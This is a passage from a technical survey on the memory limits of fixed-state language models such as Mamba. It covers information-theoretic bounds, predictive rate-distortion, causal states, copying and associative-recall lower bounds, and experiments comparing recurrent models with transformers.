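| 4/k^0.5 (β = 0.5) | 180 tokens | 1,600 tokens |
| 4/k^0.2 (β = 0.8) | 420,000 tokens | 100 million tokens |

The two bounds together give an estimate of the excess loss that a state the size of Mamba-130M's would cause on a text of unlimited length. The state holds 9.4 million bits, enough to store the last 604,000 tokens verbatim. With c = 4 and β = 0.8, a predictor that stored exactly those tokens would have an excess loss of 0.28 bits per token, so the best possible use of the state has at most that much. An unlimited past shares 5m^0.8 bits with the next m tokens, so the excess loss over those tokens is at least 5m^0.8 − 9.4 million bits. Per token, this lower bound is largest at about m = 520 million,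 where it is 0.07 bits. The unavoidable excess loss is therefore between 0.07 and 0.28 bits per token. With β = 0.5 instead, it is at most 0.005 bits per token.

These figures extrapolate a power law far beyond the lengths at which anyone has measured it. In the experiment with books, by comparison, the small Mamba trailed GPT-2 by 0.19 bits per token at a length where its bounded state need not make its predictions any worse.

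### The least memory for a given loss

A state of I(X;Y) bits is not always enough to predict as well as the full past, even though the bound I(X;Y) − B is zero at that size. Sharan and colleagues cite a proof that for some sources, a summary that preserves everything relevant to the future must be exponentially larger than the information that past and future share.

The coin with an unknown bias shows a milder version. After 1,023 flips, the number of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,023, so storing it takes 10 bits. Exact probabilities for the next flips require all 10 bits, because each count implies a different estimate of the bias. Yet the first 1,023 flips share only about 3.9 bits of information with the next 1,023. A state that records only which sixteenth of the range the count falls into takes 4 bits and still carries about 3.3 of the 3.9 bits. Storing the other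 6 bits would reduce the total prediction loss over the next 1,023 flips by only about 0.6 bits.

Predictive rate-distortion describes this trade-off for any source. The rate is I(X;Z), the information that the state keeps about the past, and the distortion is the excess loss I(X;Y|Z). The rate-distortion curve gives the smallest distortion that any summary can achieve at each rate. The rate is never more than the number of bits in the state. *Structure or Noise?* (2007) introduced the idea as a way to build smaller models that capture as much predictive information as possible at a fixed complexity. When the source is known, *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014) calculates the curve by first merging all pasts that imply the same probabilities for every future, then compressing the merged groups. For the coin, each group contains the pasts with the same number of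 heads.

Nobody knows the groups for natural language, so Hahn and Futrell (2019), in *Estimating Predictive Rate–Distortion Curves via Neural Variational Inference*, estimated the curve with neural networks. One LSTM read 15 words and turned them into a list of numbers with random noise added, which limited how much information the list could convey (the rate). A second LSTM predicted the next 15 words from the noisy list. Training minimized the prediction loss plus the rate times a penalty. Hahn and Futrell varied the penalty over about 120 runs per language to trace a curve for each of English, Russian, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese.

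All five curves had a similar shape. For English, Hahn and Futrell estimated that the two stretches share about 5 bits of information in total. According to their fitted formula, a summary of about 7 bits captures half of that information, one of about 36 bits captures 90%, and one of 87 bits, near the highest rate they measured, captures 98%. The estimated totals for the other languages ranged from 2.5 bits for Russian to 6.5 for Japanese. Hahn and Futrell conclude that a small memory is enough for approximate prediction, but that more accurate prediction requires a very detailed one. They suspect that exact prediction may require unlimited memory even for single sentences.

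The memory estimates are probably too high. Hahn and Futrell tested their method on copying random strings of 15 symbols, where they knew the right answer. It overestimated the rate with 3 million training examples and needed 6 million to get close, while the language collections had only 0.9 to 2 million words. The estimates of shared information are probably too low, because an LSTM trained on so little text misses much of the information 15 words carry about the next 15.

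Fifteen words are also far too few to measure dependence between distant pages. At the highest rates, the summaries stored more than ten bits for every bit they provided about the future. If this ratio were a hundred for a 4,096-token passage from a book, whose halves share up to 2,400 bits, a state would need about 240,000 bits. That is a fortieth of the nominal capacity of Mamba-130M, so the memory needed for near-exact prediction doesn't explain the early shortfall of small Mamba models either, unless the ratio grows steeply with length.

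### Long memory in linear forecasting

For one simple kind of long memory, it is known almost completely how much a small state worsens prediction. *The Cost of Long Memory* (Song, 2026) studies predicting the next value in a series of numbers when the best forecast is a weighted sum of all past values. The weight on the value j steps back is proportional to j^(−α), with α greater than 1. A linear state with r entries can produce only certain weights. In the simplest case, each entry fades by a constant factor at every step, so the weights are sums of r exponentials. The paper studies how many entries the state needs to keep its extra squared error, compared with the best forecast, below τ.

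Song proves that the best achievable error with r entries falls as e^(−√r), up to constants in the exponent, so the number of entries needed for error τ grows only as log²(1/τ). A power law is a mixture of exponentials with all possible decay rates, and a few well-chosen rates can approximate it. The number of factors of ten in the time spans to cover grows as log(1/τ), and so does the number of rates needed for each factor, which gives the square. To prove that no state with r entries can achieve a smaller error, up to the same constants, Song arranges the weights in a matrix. Any such state produces a matrix of rank at most r, while the singular values of the power law's matrix fall no faster than e^(−√r), up to constants.

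A window is much less efficient than a hidden state here. With α = 1.5, the window's error falls as the inverse square of its length. Reducing the error from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ then takes a window about 32 times as long, while a hidden state needs only about four times as many entries.

The entries must, however, fade very slowly. Song shows this for nonlinear recurrent networks as well, provided that they are uniformly stable: if two copies of the network start in different states and read the same input, the distance between the states shrinks by at least a factor ρ < 1 at each step. The influence of an input j steps back is then at most a constant times ρ^(j−1). With ρ = 0.99 and a constant of 1, the influence after 2,000 steps is below 2 × 10⁻⁹, while a power law with α = 1.5 calls for a weight of 10⁻⁵. To reach an error of τ, the network must satisfy

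−ln ρ ≤ C τ^(1/(2α−1)) log(e/τ)

where C doesn't depend on τ. For α = 1.5, a hundredfold lower error requires 1 − ρ to be about ten times smaller, apart from the logarithm. At ρ = 1, differences between states no longer have to fade, and this includes rounding errors. Beyond 1, they can grow. The condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

In Song's experiments, small models with a fixed ρ learned three targets from 64-step sequences. The widest linear state space model left 1.1% of the variance unexplained for the power law and 0.0007% for an exponential that faded at rate ρ. For an exponential that faded more slowly than ρ allowed, it left 4.5%, and widening the model did not help. The difficulty therefore depends on how slowly the target fades compared with the network, and a power law is not hard in itself. As ρ approached 1, the linear model kept improving, while a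 gated recurrent network stopped improving with some error remaining.

The log² law is encouraging for fixed-state models, but it may not carry over to text, chiefly because these series contain very little predictive information. When α is above 1, the extra uncertainty from using a window of only L values falls faster than 1/L, so the total shared information is bounded. Song also analyzes fractional noise, a standard model of long memory. Its extra variance, relative to the unavoidable variance, falls as d²/L, where d, between 0 and 0.5, sets the strength of the memory. Since the entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, the shared information then grows logarithmically with length. For d = 0.4, each doubling of the length adds only 0.08 bits, and two stretches of a million values share about 2.1 bits. Books share roughly a thousand times as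 much within 4,096 tokens, and the measurements suggest that this amount grows as a power of the length.

The forecaster also has an easier task because its weights never change. It knows how much each value will count later, so it can combine values as they arrive. A reader doesn't know on page two that the key will matter. *Prediction Is Not a Sufficient Memory State* (Jenkinson Alvarez, 2026) shows the disadvantage this uncertainty creates in ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights.

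Suppose every example so far had an outcome of 0, so the current prediction is 0 for any input. In one history, two features of the examples tended to have the same sign, and in another they tended to have opposite signs. Then a new example arrives in which only the first feature is present and the outcome is 1. In Jenkinson Alvarez's worked example, the prediction for the second feature alone becomes −2/7 after the first history and +2/7 after the second. If a state merged the two histories because their predictions agreed, the best prediction it can make for both is 0. This is compatible with Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi's theorem, which requires the state to predict correctly after every continuation, not just at one moment.

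For d features, the state must therefore track s = d(d+1)/2 numbers that have no effect on current predictions. With B bits of state, the best achievable squared error on a random new example and query falls as 2^(−2B/s), so each fourfold reduction in error requires s more bits. That is 5,050 bits for 100 features and about 500,000 for 1,000. The log² law does not depend on the number of possible questions in this way, because its setting has only one. Jenkinson Alvarez's result is likewise about a specific computation and makes no prediction for trained language models.

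Song's stability condition also has a narrower scope, because it assumes that states converge at least at rate ρ whatever the input, but Mamba uses the current token to set how fast its state fades. A selective model like this can keep an entry in its state almost unchanged over pages of irrelevant text and clear it when the subject changes. Song notes that such models can fall outside the theorem.

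## Why can keeping a state up to date cost more than describing it?

A fixed-state model cannot reread earlier text, so its state must hold enough information both to make predictions now and to compute the next state when the next token arrives. The second requirement can take far more memory than the first. Suppose ten people are in a room in a story. Their number fits in four bits, but if the next sentence is "The villagers left", a reader who kept only the number can't update it without knowing how many of the ten were villagers.

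### Counting the last n bits

A simple case is a stream of zeros and ones in which a model must keep track of how many of the last n bits were ones. For n = 512, the count takes ten bits to write down. When a new bit arrives, the oldest bit leaves the window, and the count must go down by one if that bit was a one. The count alone doesn't show whether it was.

Keeping an exact count of the ones in the last n bits requires n bits of memory, as much as storing the whole window. Suppose two different windows left the model in the same state. We can append zeros to both until the newest position where they differ is the oldest position left in the window. The model has read the same zeros from the same state, so it gives the same count for both, but the true counts differ by one. Each of the 2^n possible windows therefore needs its own state.

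In November 2026, Feng and Meng worked out how much memory an approximate count takes. Their source starts with n fair coin flips. Each later bit copies the one n places earlier, but flips it with probability (1 − δ)/2, where δ is between 0 and 1/2. With δ = 0.02, a bit matches its original 51% of the time. Any n consecutive bits are still independent fair flips, so a model with no memory that always answers n/2 has a mean squared error of n/4.

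The theorem covers tolerances below that level. The mean squared error may be at most E² at every moment, where E² ≤ cn for some fixed c below 1/4. For large n, the least memory that achieves this lies between two constant multiples of

n/(1 + E²) + log₂ n

bits, and the constants depend only on c. If the tolerance E stays fixed as the window grows, the memory grows in proportion to n. If E² grows in proportion to n, the memory grows only as log n. Even then, an encoder that saw the whole window at once would need less. For E² = n/16, it could choose among 13 labels, or four bits, however long the window is.

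To prove that the first term is necessary, we can divide the window into blocks of L bits and let the model read on. As each old block leaves and a new one enters, the true count changes by the difference between the two blocks' counts. Anyone who has the model's state and the new bits can therefore run the model forward and estimate each old block's count with a mean squared error of at most 4E². The new bits are noisy copies of the old ones, so on their own they leave the old block's count uncertain by an amount of order √L. Once L is a large enough multiple of 1 + E², running the model gives at least one bit of information about each old block that the new bits don't supply. That bit must come from the state, so the state holds at least n/L bits. The log n term comes from the memory needed to form the first count, before any bit has left the window.

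For n = 512 and δ = 0.02, Feng and Meng give a design with a typical error of 2.5. It stores the number of ones in each of the last six complete 99-bit blocks, plus a running count for the current block. The only error comes from the block partly outside the window, because the model estimates its remaining ones in proportion to how much of the block is still inside.

| Task for a window of 512 bits | Memory |
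|---|---|
| write down the exact count once | 10 bits |
| keep a count with a typical error of 2.5 | at most 47 bits |
| keep a count that is never off by more than 2.5 | 102 to 174 bits |
| keep the exact count | 512 bits |

The 47 bits don't include the position within the current block, because the theorem assumes that the model is given the time. Storing the position would take another seven bits. The 47 bits may also not be the minimum, because the proof of the lower bound uses blocks of more than a thousand bits and so doesn't apply to a window this short.

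The memory needed to keep the count up to date depends on how the stream continues as well as on what each window looks like. If the stream kept repeating its first n bits, each window would still consist of independent fair flips, but the count would never change, so a model could count once and store the answer in ten bits.

In Feng and Meng's source, the count also matters for prediction. The next n bits are noisy copies of the current window, so the probability that they will all be ones depends on how many ones the window has. But the window barely helps predict the next bit alone. With δ = 0.02, a model that ignores the past and always predicts 50% has an excess loss of only 0.0003 bits per token. Training on next-token loss would therefore do little to make such a model remember the window, even though estimating the probability that the next n bits are all ones requires it.

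### Causal states

The work on predictive rate-distortion grouped together all pasts that imply the same probabilities for every future, and these groups are called causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that the causal state predicts as well as the entire past, and that any other state that predicts equally well has at least as much entropy. The current causal state and the next token also determine the next causal state. Two pasts that imply the same probabilities for every future must still do so after the same token x arrives, because any difference would already have appeared in the probability of some future that begins with x.

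The entropy of the causal states is called the statistical complexity. It is at least as large as the information that the whole past shares with the whole future, by the same argument as for the states of a hidden Markov model. The gap is H(S | future), the uncertainty that remains about the causal state S even when the entire future is known.

Gu, Wiesner and colleagues (2011), in *Occam's Quantum Razor*, illustrate the gap with a coin in a box. At each step, someone shakes the box, the coin turns over with probability p, and an observer records which side is up. Only the last observation matters for the future, so there are two equally likely causal states and the statistical complexity is 1 bit. The past and future share 1 − H(p) bits of information, where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. This is 0.53 bits for p = 0.1, 0.28 for p = 0.2 and 0.03 for p = 0.4.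 As p approaches 1/2, the last observation becomes almost useless, but exact prediction still requires it. According to *Occam's Quantum Strop* (2015), the two causal states merge only at p = 1/2, where the memory needed drops from one bit to none.

The moving-window source is a set of n such coins observed in turn, each with p = (1 − δ)/2 and each needing one bit of state. For n = 512 and δ = 0.02, its statistical complexity is 512 bits, while its past and future share only 0.15 bits. A one-bit state would satisfy the growth condition of Chen and colleagues, which compares the state's size with predictive information. Their condition is a lower bound, and here it is too low by a factor of about 500, or 3,500 if statistical complexity is compared directly with predictive information.

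In ordinary sources, the gap between the state needed for prediction and the information shared by past and future can be modest. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) analyzes a source that outputs a fair random bit. If the bit is one, the source outputs another one. If it is zero, the source outputs a second random bit and then a one. Predicting the sequence exactly takes 1.52 bits of state, while its past and future share 1.25 bits. Predicting it from right to left takes 1.85 bits of state, although the shared information is the same.

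A large statistical complexity doesn't imply a large loss from a small state, because it counts two pasts as different however slightly their futures differ. Merging pasts with similar futures often loses little predictive information. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, note that most sources have infinitely many causal states, even among those that a finite hidden Markov model can generate, so no finite state predicts them exactly. But if the state may lose d bits of the information shared by past and future, the memory required grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/d. This result assumes that the total shared information is finite, which the measurements on books leave in doubt.

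### Answering questions and generating text

Feng and Meng's second result concerns hidden Markov sources, for which rounding works well if the model only has to answer questions. Their example is an alarm that depends on an unseen regime. At each step, the alarm sounds with probability 1/10 in the quiet regime and 9/10 in the busy regime. The regime stays the same from one step to the next with probability 4/5.

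All the information the past contains about the future is in one number, the belief, which is the probability that the next regime is the busy one. If the belief is 0.5 and the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the regime was busy to 0.9. Because the regime may then change, the new belief is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A second alarm raises it to about 0.78. Different alarm sequences of the same length always lead to different beliefs, so this source has infinitely many causal states, although its past and future share at most one bit.

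A finite state must store a rounded belief. To estimate the probability of a future event, such as an alarm sounding in the next thousand steps, the model averages the event's probabilities under the two regimes, weighted by the belief. If both weights are within a factor of e^ε of the true ones, the estimate is within the same factor of the true probability, however far ahead the model predicts. The error stays bounded even though the model rounds after every token, because the influence of old regimes gradually fades. On a suitable scale, each update shrinks the existing error to at most 60% and adds one new rounding error, so the total never exceeds 2.5 rounding errors. The number of belief values needed is proportional to 1/ε, so the memory needed is about log(1/ε) bits.

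This argument depends on the source forgetting its past, which the theorem ensures by requiring that every regime can follow every other. In a text about permanent facts, such as where the key is, an early error would not fade.

When the model generates the next T tokens itself, it samples each token from its own probabilities and then updates its rounded belief from that token. The probability it gives a whole continuation is the product of T next-token probabilities, so if each is slightly too low, the errors add up on a logarithmic scale. To keep every continuation's probability within a factor of e^ε of its true value, the model can round its belief to a precision of order ε/T, which takes about log(T/ε) bits.

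Better rounding can't avoid the dependence on T. If the visible tokens determine the state, a model with K states can produce at most K different next-token distributions at any step, while the true source has infinitely many. The model therefore loses at least some minimum amount on average at every step, and by the chain rule these losses add up. For sources with two regimes, Feng and Meng prove that memory must grow as log(T/ε), whether the limit applies to each continuation or to the expected total loss.

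The table gives the number of states for the alarm example with ε = 0.1. The counts in the second column include only states that the model can reach. The last column gives the smallest number that Feng and Meng could not rule out.

| Task | States in their design | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| answer any question about the future | 29 (5 bits) | 6 |
| generate 100 tokens, every continuation accurate | 257 (9 bits) | 6 |
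| generate 10,000 tokens, every continuation accurate | 3,139 (12 bits) | 11 |
| generate 100 tokens, expected total loss limited | 51 (6 bits) | 4 |
| generate 10,000 tokens, expected total loss limited | 183 (8 bits) | 11 |

The table alone doesn't prove that generation needs more memory than answering questions in this example, because the lower bound for generation, 11 states, is below the 29 that suffice for questions. The theorem proves it for long enough texts but doesn't determine exactly how fast the requirement grows. Each time T doubles, the memory required for accurate continuations grows by between 0.065 bits and one bit.

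In a simulation, a model that rounded its belief to one of 17 values was only about 2% off at each token of a long run of alarms, but after 16,384 alarms its probability for the whole run was off by a factor of e^356. Such a run is extremely unlikely, so the average over typical texts is more informative. Over 4,096 tokens, the model's expected total loss was 1.7 nats (about 2.5 bits), and it kept growing in proportion to length.

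### Two ways to remove the dependence on length

The first is private randomness. At the start of the continuation, the model draws a regime at random according to its belief, then simulates the source from there, switching regimes at random as the source does. It uses the rounded belief only once, so the error stays within a factor of e^ε for texts of any length. In the alarm example this takes 31 states, 29 for the belief and two for the regime, which still fit in five bits. When Feng and Meng started such a simulation from the same 17 belief values, the total loss over 4,096 tokens was 0.0005 nats.

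The difference resembles that between two writers of a detective story. One secretly picks the thief at random on page one, with the right odds. The other never decides, and after every sentence works out from the text so far how likely each suspect is to be the thief. Both could produce the same distribution of stories, but the second writer has to keep those odds precise for the whole book.

The second way is to allow an error of *a* per token instead of a fixed total. The total allowance over *T* tokens is then *aT*, and the memory needed is about log(1/*a*) bits for any length. Perplexity also measures error per token, but an excess loss of 0.01 bits per token, which looks negligible, adds up to 100 bits over 10,000 tokens.

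Whether that matters depends on what the text is for. If the total is at most 0.1 nats, the probability of any event differs by at most about 22 percentage points between the model's texts and the source's. If the total grows with length, a statistical test can eventually tell the two apart. A story can be distinguishable from human writing and still be good, but a simulation used to estimate how often something happens over a long period needs the total to stay small.

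### Recurrent models that write long texts

Feng and Meng extend the lower bound to a fixed-state "student" that imitates a "teacher", which can be any language model continuing a given prompt. The theorem requires that the prompt and the tokens written so far determine the student's state, which is true in ordinary generation because the student samples only tokens. A student with b bits of state has at most 2^b next-token distributions at each step. Its total loss relative to the teacher is at least twice the sum, over all steps, of the average squared distance from the teacher's distribution to the nearest of these. A transformer's cache counts towards b, so the bound loosens as the cache grows.

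The size of this bound depends on how varied the teacher's next-token distributions are, which nobody has measured, but we can calculate an upper limit. To keep the total loss below 0.1 nats over 10,000 tokens, the model's distributions must typically stay within about 0.002 of the teacher's. A distribution over a vocabulary of 50,280 tokens has 50,279 free numbers, and about ten bits for each is enough for that precision. The bound therefore can't exceed about half a million bits, a twentieth of the nominal capacity of Mamba-130M, so accumulating error over texts of this length doesn't prove that such a model's state is too small.

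However, the bound lets the student use the best possible set of distributions at every step, whether or not the student can compute its next state from the current one. The moving-window result shows how much this can understate the memory needed. At δ = 0.02, predicting the next token takes almost no memory, but keeping the count takes memory proportional to the window size. Feng and Meng leave open which teachers have recurrent students that come close to the bound. For a teacher that writes a novel, the answer depends on how many details it may still use later, most of which don't affect the next word.

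Developers who have the teacher can measure the accumulated error directly. They sample continuations from the teacher, run the student on them with its own state, and add up the student's excess loss at each token. The sum is the total loss that the theorem bounds. If the student instead runs on human-written text or uses the teacher's cache, its per-token excess losses no longer add up to this total.

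A recurrent model can also use private randomness, at least in principle. It could sample tokens that readers don't see, such as a decision about who took the key, and let them shape its state. If it keeps a transcript of those tokens, the transcript counts as memory, but in the alarm example the model needs to keep only the current regime. Hidden tokens help with accumulating rounding errors but don't restore a detail that the state has already lost.

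## When must the state grow in proportion to the text?

A model can discard most of a text if the continuation depends only on a summary of it. No summary is enough if the continuation may depend on any detail of the past and the details are random, so that none helps predict another. The minimum memory such a task requires grows in proportion to the length of the text. This follows from a counting argument and holds for any model with a fixed-size state, regardless of how many parameters it has or how much it computes per token.

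### Copying a random string

Suppose a model reads n tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of V, then a marker, and must then write the same n tokens again. As with the exact count over a moving window, a model that never fails needs a separate state for each of the Vⁿ possible strings, since from the same state it would write the same copy. This takes

log₂ Vⁿ = n log₂ V bits

For 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, this is 15,600 bits.

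*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to models that sometimes fail. The state after the marker determines everything the model will write, so a model with B bits of state can copy at most 2^B of the Vⁿ possible strings correctly. With ten bits too few, it succeeds on at most one string in 1,024. This limit applies only to perfect copies, so a state with room for 990 of the 1,000 tokens can still get 99% of the tokens right.

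A string of n tokens and its copy share n log₂ V bits, so their predictive information grows with an exponent β of exactly 1. The excess loss per token therefore doesn't shrink as the string gets longer, whereas it does for any β below 1. With a state of B bits, the excess loss is at least log₂ V − B/n bits per copied token, which approaches log₂ V, or 15.6 bits, as n grows.

Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that copies strings. At each step it looks at the last few tokens it has written, say eight, finds the same eight in the original string, and writes the token that followed them. In the first layer, one head averages over the last token, the next over the last two, and so on. Subtracting neighbouring averages, suitably scaled, gives each of the last eight tokens separately, so every position in the original gets a key that encodes the eight tokens before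 it. In the second layer, a single head compares the eight most recent tokens with all these keys and returns the token at the position whose key matches.

The method fails only if a run of n tokens repeats in the original. For a random string of L tokens, the probability of this is below L²/Vⁿ, which is about 5 in a million for 1,000 random letters and runs of eight. Doubling the string's length requires only slightly longer runs, so the transformer's parameters need to grow only logarithmically with the length. Its cache must grow in proportion to the length, as the counting argument shows.

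Nishikawa and Suzuki (2024) prove a theorem that seems to contradict that argument, but it limits the model's parameters, not its state. In *State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection*, they show that two state space layers, combined with ordinary neural network layers, can copy a string of n tokens with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log n. They conclude that this avoids the need for memory proportional to n. However, each state space layer computes its output from a window as long as the string, so running the model requires storing that window or an equally detailed record of it. The parameter bound is also far too large to be of practical use, because it contains the 42nd power of log n, which is about 10³⁵ for a string of 1,000 tokens.

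### Looking up one pair in a list

In associative recall, the model reads a list of key-value pairs, then one of the keys, and must return the matching value. This seems less demanding than copying because the model writes only one token, but it can't know in advance which value it will need.

Suppose a model reads a list of 1,000 key-value pairs, with keys and values from a vocabulary of 50,000, and must then recall the value for any key. If two lists have the same keys but differ in even one value, the model must be in different states after reading them, because it may be asked for that value. For a fixed set of keys, there are 50,000^1,000 ways to fill in the values, so the state needs at least 15,600 bits. Storing the whole list word for word takes 31,200 bits. The order of the pairs doesn't matter for recall, and dropping it saves log₂(1,000!), or about 8,500 bits, so a sorted table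 of 22,700 bits is always enough.

| Task on a list of 1,000 random pairs | Memory |
|---|---|
| say how many pairs there were | 10 bits |
| return the value of a key named before the list | about 31 bits |
| return the value of a key named after the list | between 15,600 and 22,700 bits |
| repeat the list in order | 31,200 bits |

The second and third rows differ only in when the question comes. If it comes first, the model has to store only the key in the question and, once it appears, the key's value. Jelassi and colleagues tested the effect of order by training models to find a short run of tokens in a string and return what followed it. They trained on strings of at most 30 tokens and tested on longer ones. When the run came before the string, Mamba kept perfect accuracy on the longer strings. When it came afterwards, Mamba did poorly on anything longer than its training strings, while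 the transformers lost little accuracy up to 100 tokens.

When the text contains only one question, predictive information underestimates the memory this task requires, because it measures what a typical continuation uses, while the state must be ready for every continuation. The list shares 21 bits with a continuation made up of one key and its value. About 16 of these bits are the value, and the rest come from knowing that the key is on the list. A 21-bit state would satisfy a condition that the state be at least as large as the predictive information, yet it would almost always give the wrong answer. If the continuation includes questions about every key, the shared information rises to the full 22,700 bits.

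Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, proved that to recall items from a list, a recurrent model needs a state proportional to the list's length, even if the model is often wrong. Their proof uses a problem from communication theory. Alice has N yes-or-no answers and must send Bob a single message before she knows which one he will want. By a known theorem, the message needs a number of bits proportional to N, even if Bob may be wrong a third of the time. Alice could feed her answers to a recurrent model as a numbered list and send Bob the model's state. Bob would then enter the number of the answer he wants and read off the model's output. Because the state serves as the message, it must also have a number of bits proportional to N.

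The constant can be small, though. With an error rate of one third, each answer takes only 1 − h(1/3) ≈ 0.082 bits, so 1,000 answers need at least 82 bits instead of 1,000. A corollary for Mamba mistakenly adds the layer's width to the number of values per channel. It should multiply them, because a Mamba layer stores that many values for every channel.

### Constant cost, constant state and recall

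In *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, Yan Zhou combines the limit on recall with the cost of computing. The paper lists three desirable properties: the cost per token doesn't grow with the text, the state doesn't grow with the text, and the number of pairs a model can recall at a given accuracy grows in proportion to the text. No model can have all three. The limit on recall is the bound used earlier for imperfect verbatim storage, with h(ε) rounded up to 1. For a state of B bits and n random values, each recalled with probability 1 − ε, it gives

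n ≤ B / ((1 − ε) log₂ V − 1)

A model can have any two of the three properties. Mamba and other fixed-state models combine a constant state with constant compute. A model that stores every pair in a lookup table has constant compute and full recall, but its table grows. Zhou describes a model with a constant state and full recall that rereads the whole text for every question.

The triangle is a conflict between two properties, a fixed-size state and recall, because the proof uses only the size of the state. A model with a fixed-size state can't recall a number of pairs proportional to the text, however long it computes on each token. The model that rereads the text avoids this limit by keeping the text in outside storage, which the paper doesn't count as state, so its total memory still grows. An ordinary transformer has only one of the three properties, recall, since both its cache and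 the time needed to read it grow with the text.

Zhou sorts 52 architectures by these properties. Two of them, Titans and TTT, adjust some of their own weights as they process text, and some earlier work credits them with all three properties. Those weights have a fixed size, so the same limit applies. The theorem is meant to cover any accuracy better than guessing, but its formula is too loose. With 32 possible values, guessing is right 3% of the time, but the formula gives a limit only for accuracies above 20%. A tighter version of the same inequality covers the accuracies in between.

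Zhou's experiments are a weak test of the limit because the sequences were too short for any model to come close to it. The models had two layers of width 64 and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and Zhou recorded the largest number of pairs that each recalled with at least 90% accuracy. In 32-token sequences, gated linear attention recalled nine pairs, the original linear attention three and Mamba one. In 64-token sequences, they recalled four, one and one. The formula gives a limit of 18,724 pairs for a state of 65,536 bits, but a 64-token sequence has room for only 20. All the fixed-state models reached less than 0.1% of their limit.

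Zhou takes the declining share of recalled pairs as support for the theorem. But the theorem sets the same limit for a given model at both lengths, so it can't explain why gated linear attention fell from nine pairs to four. It also can't explain why a Mamba model with four times as many values per channel still recalled only one pair. Zhou suggests that models also use their state for other things, such as positions and filler tokens. These other uses can't be the whole reason, since the entire 64-token sequence takes only 320 bits to store.

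### State size and accuracy in trained models

Jelassi and colleagues point out that real states are often large enough for the task, since a thousand 32-bit numbers can store about 2,000 tokens. They therefore trained transformers and Mamba, with about 160 million parameters each, and an LSTM with 40 million to copy strings of random letters. For strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and the LSTM never learned the task. A 300-letter string contains 1,400 bits, and with Mamba's standard settings, the state of their Mamba model holds 1.6 million numbers, or 25 million bits at 16 bits each.

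The researchers then trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero on strings only slightly longer than those in training. Transformers declined more slowly, and one whose heads had limited windows, as in the theoretical construction, was still almost perfect at 1,000 letters. It apparently used the same method as the construction. When the researchers planted repeated runs in the strings, its accuracy held for runs of up to four letters and dropped for runs of five or more, as it would for a model that searches for the last five letters.

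The same researchers compared Pythia, a family of transformers with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with Mamba models of similar size. Both were pretrained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and Mamba generally had slightly better perplexity. These models date from 2023 and are small by today's standards, so their scores are of historical interest.

In one test, a model read a made-up phone book of names and ten-digit numbers and had to give the number for one name. With 70 entries or more, the smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba, which had almost seven times as many parameters. Seventy random phone numbers contain about 2,300 bits, and even Mamba-130M, which is smaller than any model in the test, has a hidden state with a nominal capacity of 9.4 million bits.

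In another test, the models had to copy passages of web text. The smallest Pythia again beat the largest Mamba by a wide margin. When the researchers shuffled the words, both families did worse, Mamba more so, and the largest Mamba never copied a 300-token passage correctly. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to the fixed size of the state, since shuffled text is harder to compress. But 300 tokens take at most 4,700 bits even without compression. Normal word order must have helped Mamba in some other way, perhaps by letting it predict the next word without having stored it.

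Arora and colleagues varied the size of the state by training several versions of each architecture with different widths, window lengths or numbers of values per channel. They trained these small models on lists of 4 to 64 pairs in 256-token sequences and tested them on up to 256 pairs in 1,024-token sequences, with several questions after each list. The table gives the number of values per layer at 1,024 tokens, calculated from their formulas.

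| Architecture | Stored values per layer | Grows with the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 131,000–262,000 | yes |
| Sliding-window attention | 2,000–262,000 | only up to the window length |
| Hyena (long convolutions) | 66,000–262,000 | yes |
| Based | 2,200–42,000 | no |
| Mamba | 1,000–12,000 | no |
| H3 (an earlier state space model) | 1,000–16,000 | no |

Within each architecture, a larger state almost always gave better recall. Full attention had perfect recall. Among the earlier fixed-state designs, Mamba recalled the most for its state size, and Based, the researchers' own combination of linear attention with a short sliding window, did better. Hyena recalled little for its state size even though its state grows with the text, so a growing state does not guarantee good recall. Arora and colleagues also prove that designs like Hyena and H3, which combine fixed filters with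 multiplication, need more layers for recall as the vocabulary grows, while attention needs only a constant number.

Here too, all the states were large enough to hold the pairs. Even with values from a vocabulary of 50,000, 256 pairs take 4,000 bits, and the smallest Mamba state in the sweep holds 16,000 at 16 bits per number. A larger state must therefore have helped by making storage and retrieval easier to learn, which suggests that effective capacity grows with nominal capacity. Wider models also have more parameters, which may explain some of the gain. The test lists were longer than any in training, so accuracy also depended on how well a model generalised to longer lists.

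A second experiment on real text comes closer to varying only the size of the state. Arora and colleagues trained four versions of Based, each with about 362 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of the Pile. The largest matrix kept by the linear attention was more than twelve times the size of the smallest. The researchers measured the loss separately on what they call associative recall tokens and on all other tokens. An associative recall token completes a pair of tokens that has already appeared in the same text but is rare in the training data, as the second half of an unusual name might. From the smallest state to the largest, the loss fell by 0.12 bits on recall tokens and by 0.03 bits on the rest. On recall tokens, the version with the largest state still had a loss 0.10 bits higher than a transformer of the same size, and the last increase in state size lowered the loss by only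 0.01 bits.

### How much ordinary text resembles a random list

The bounds in this section assume that the number of independent details the continuation may depend on grows in proportion to the length of the text. Phone books, server logs and tables of measurements come close to this because each line adds a number that can't be predicted from the rest. A table of 10,000 random six-digit numbers holds about 200,000 bits. Most prose is more repetitive. A novel mentions the same people and places repeatedly, and in a Santa Fe text, where facts recur in this way, the number of different facts grows only as n^β.

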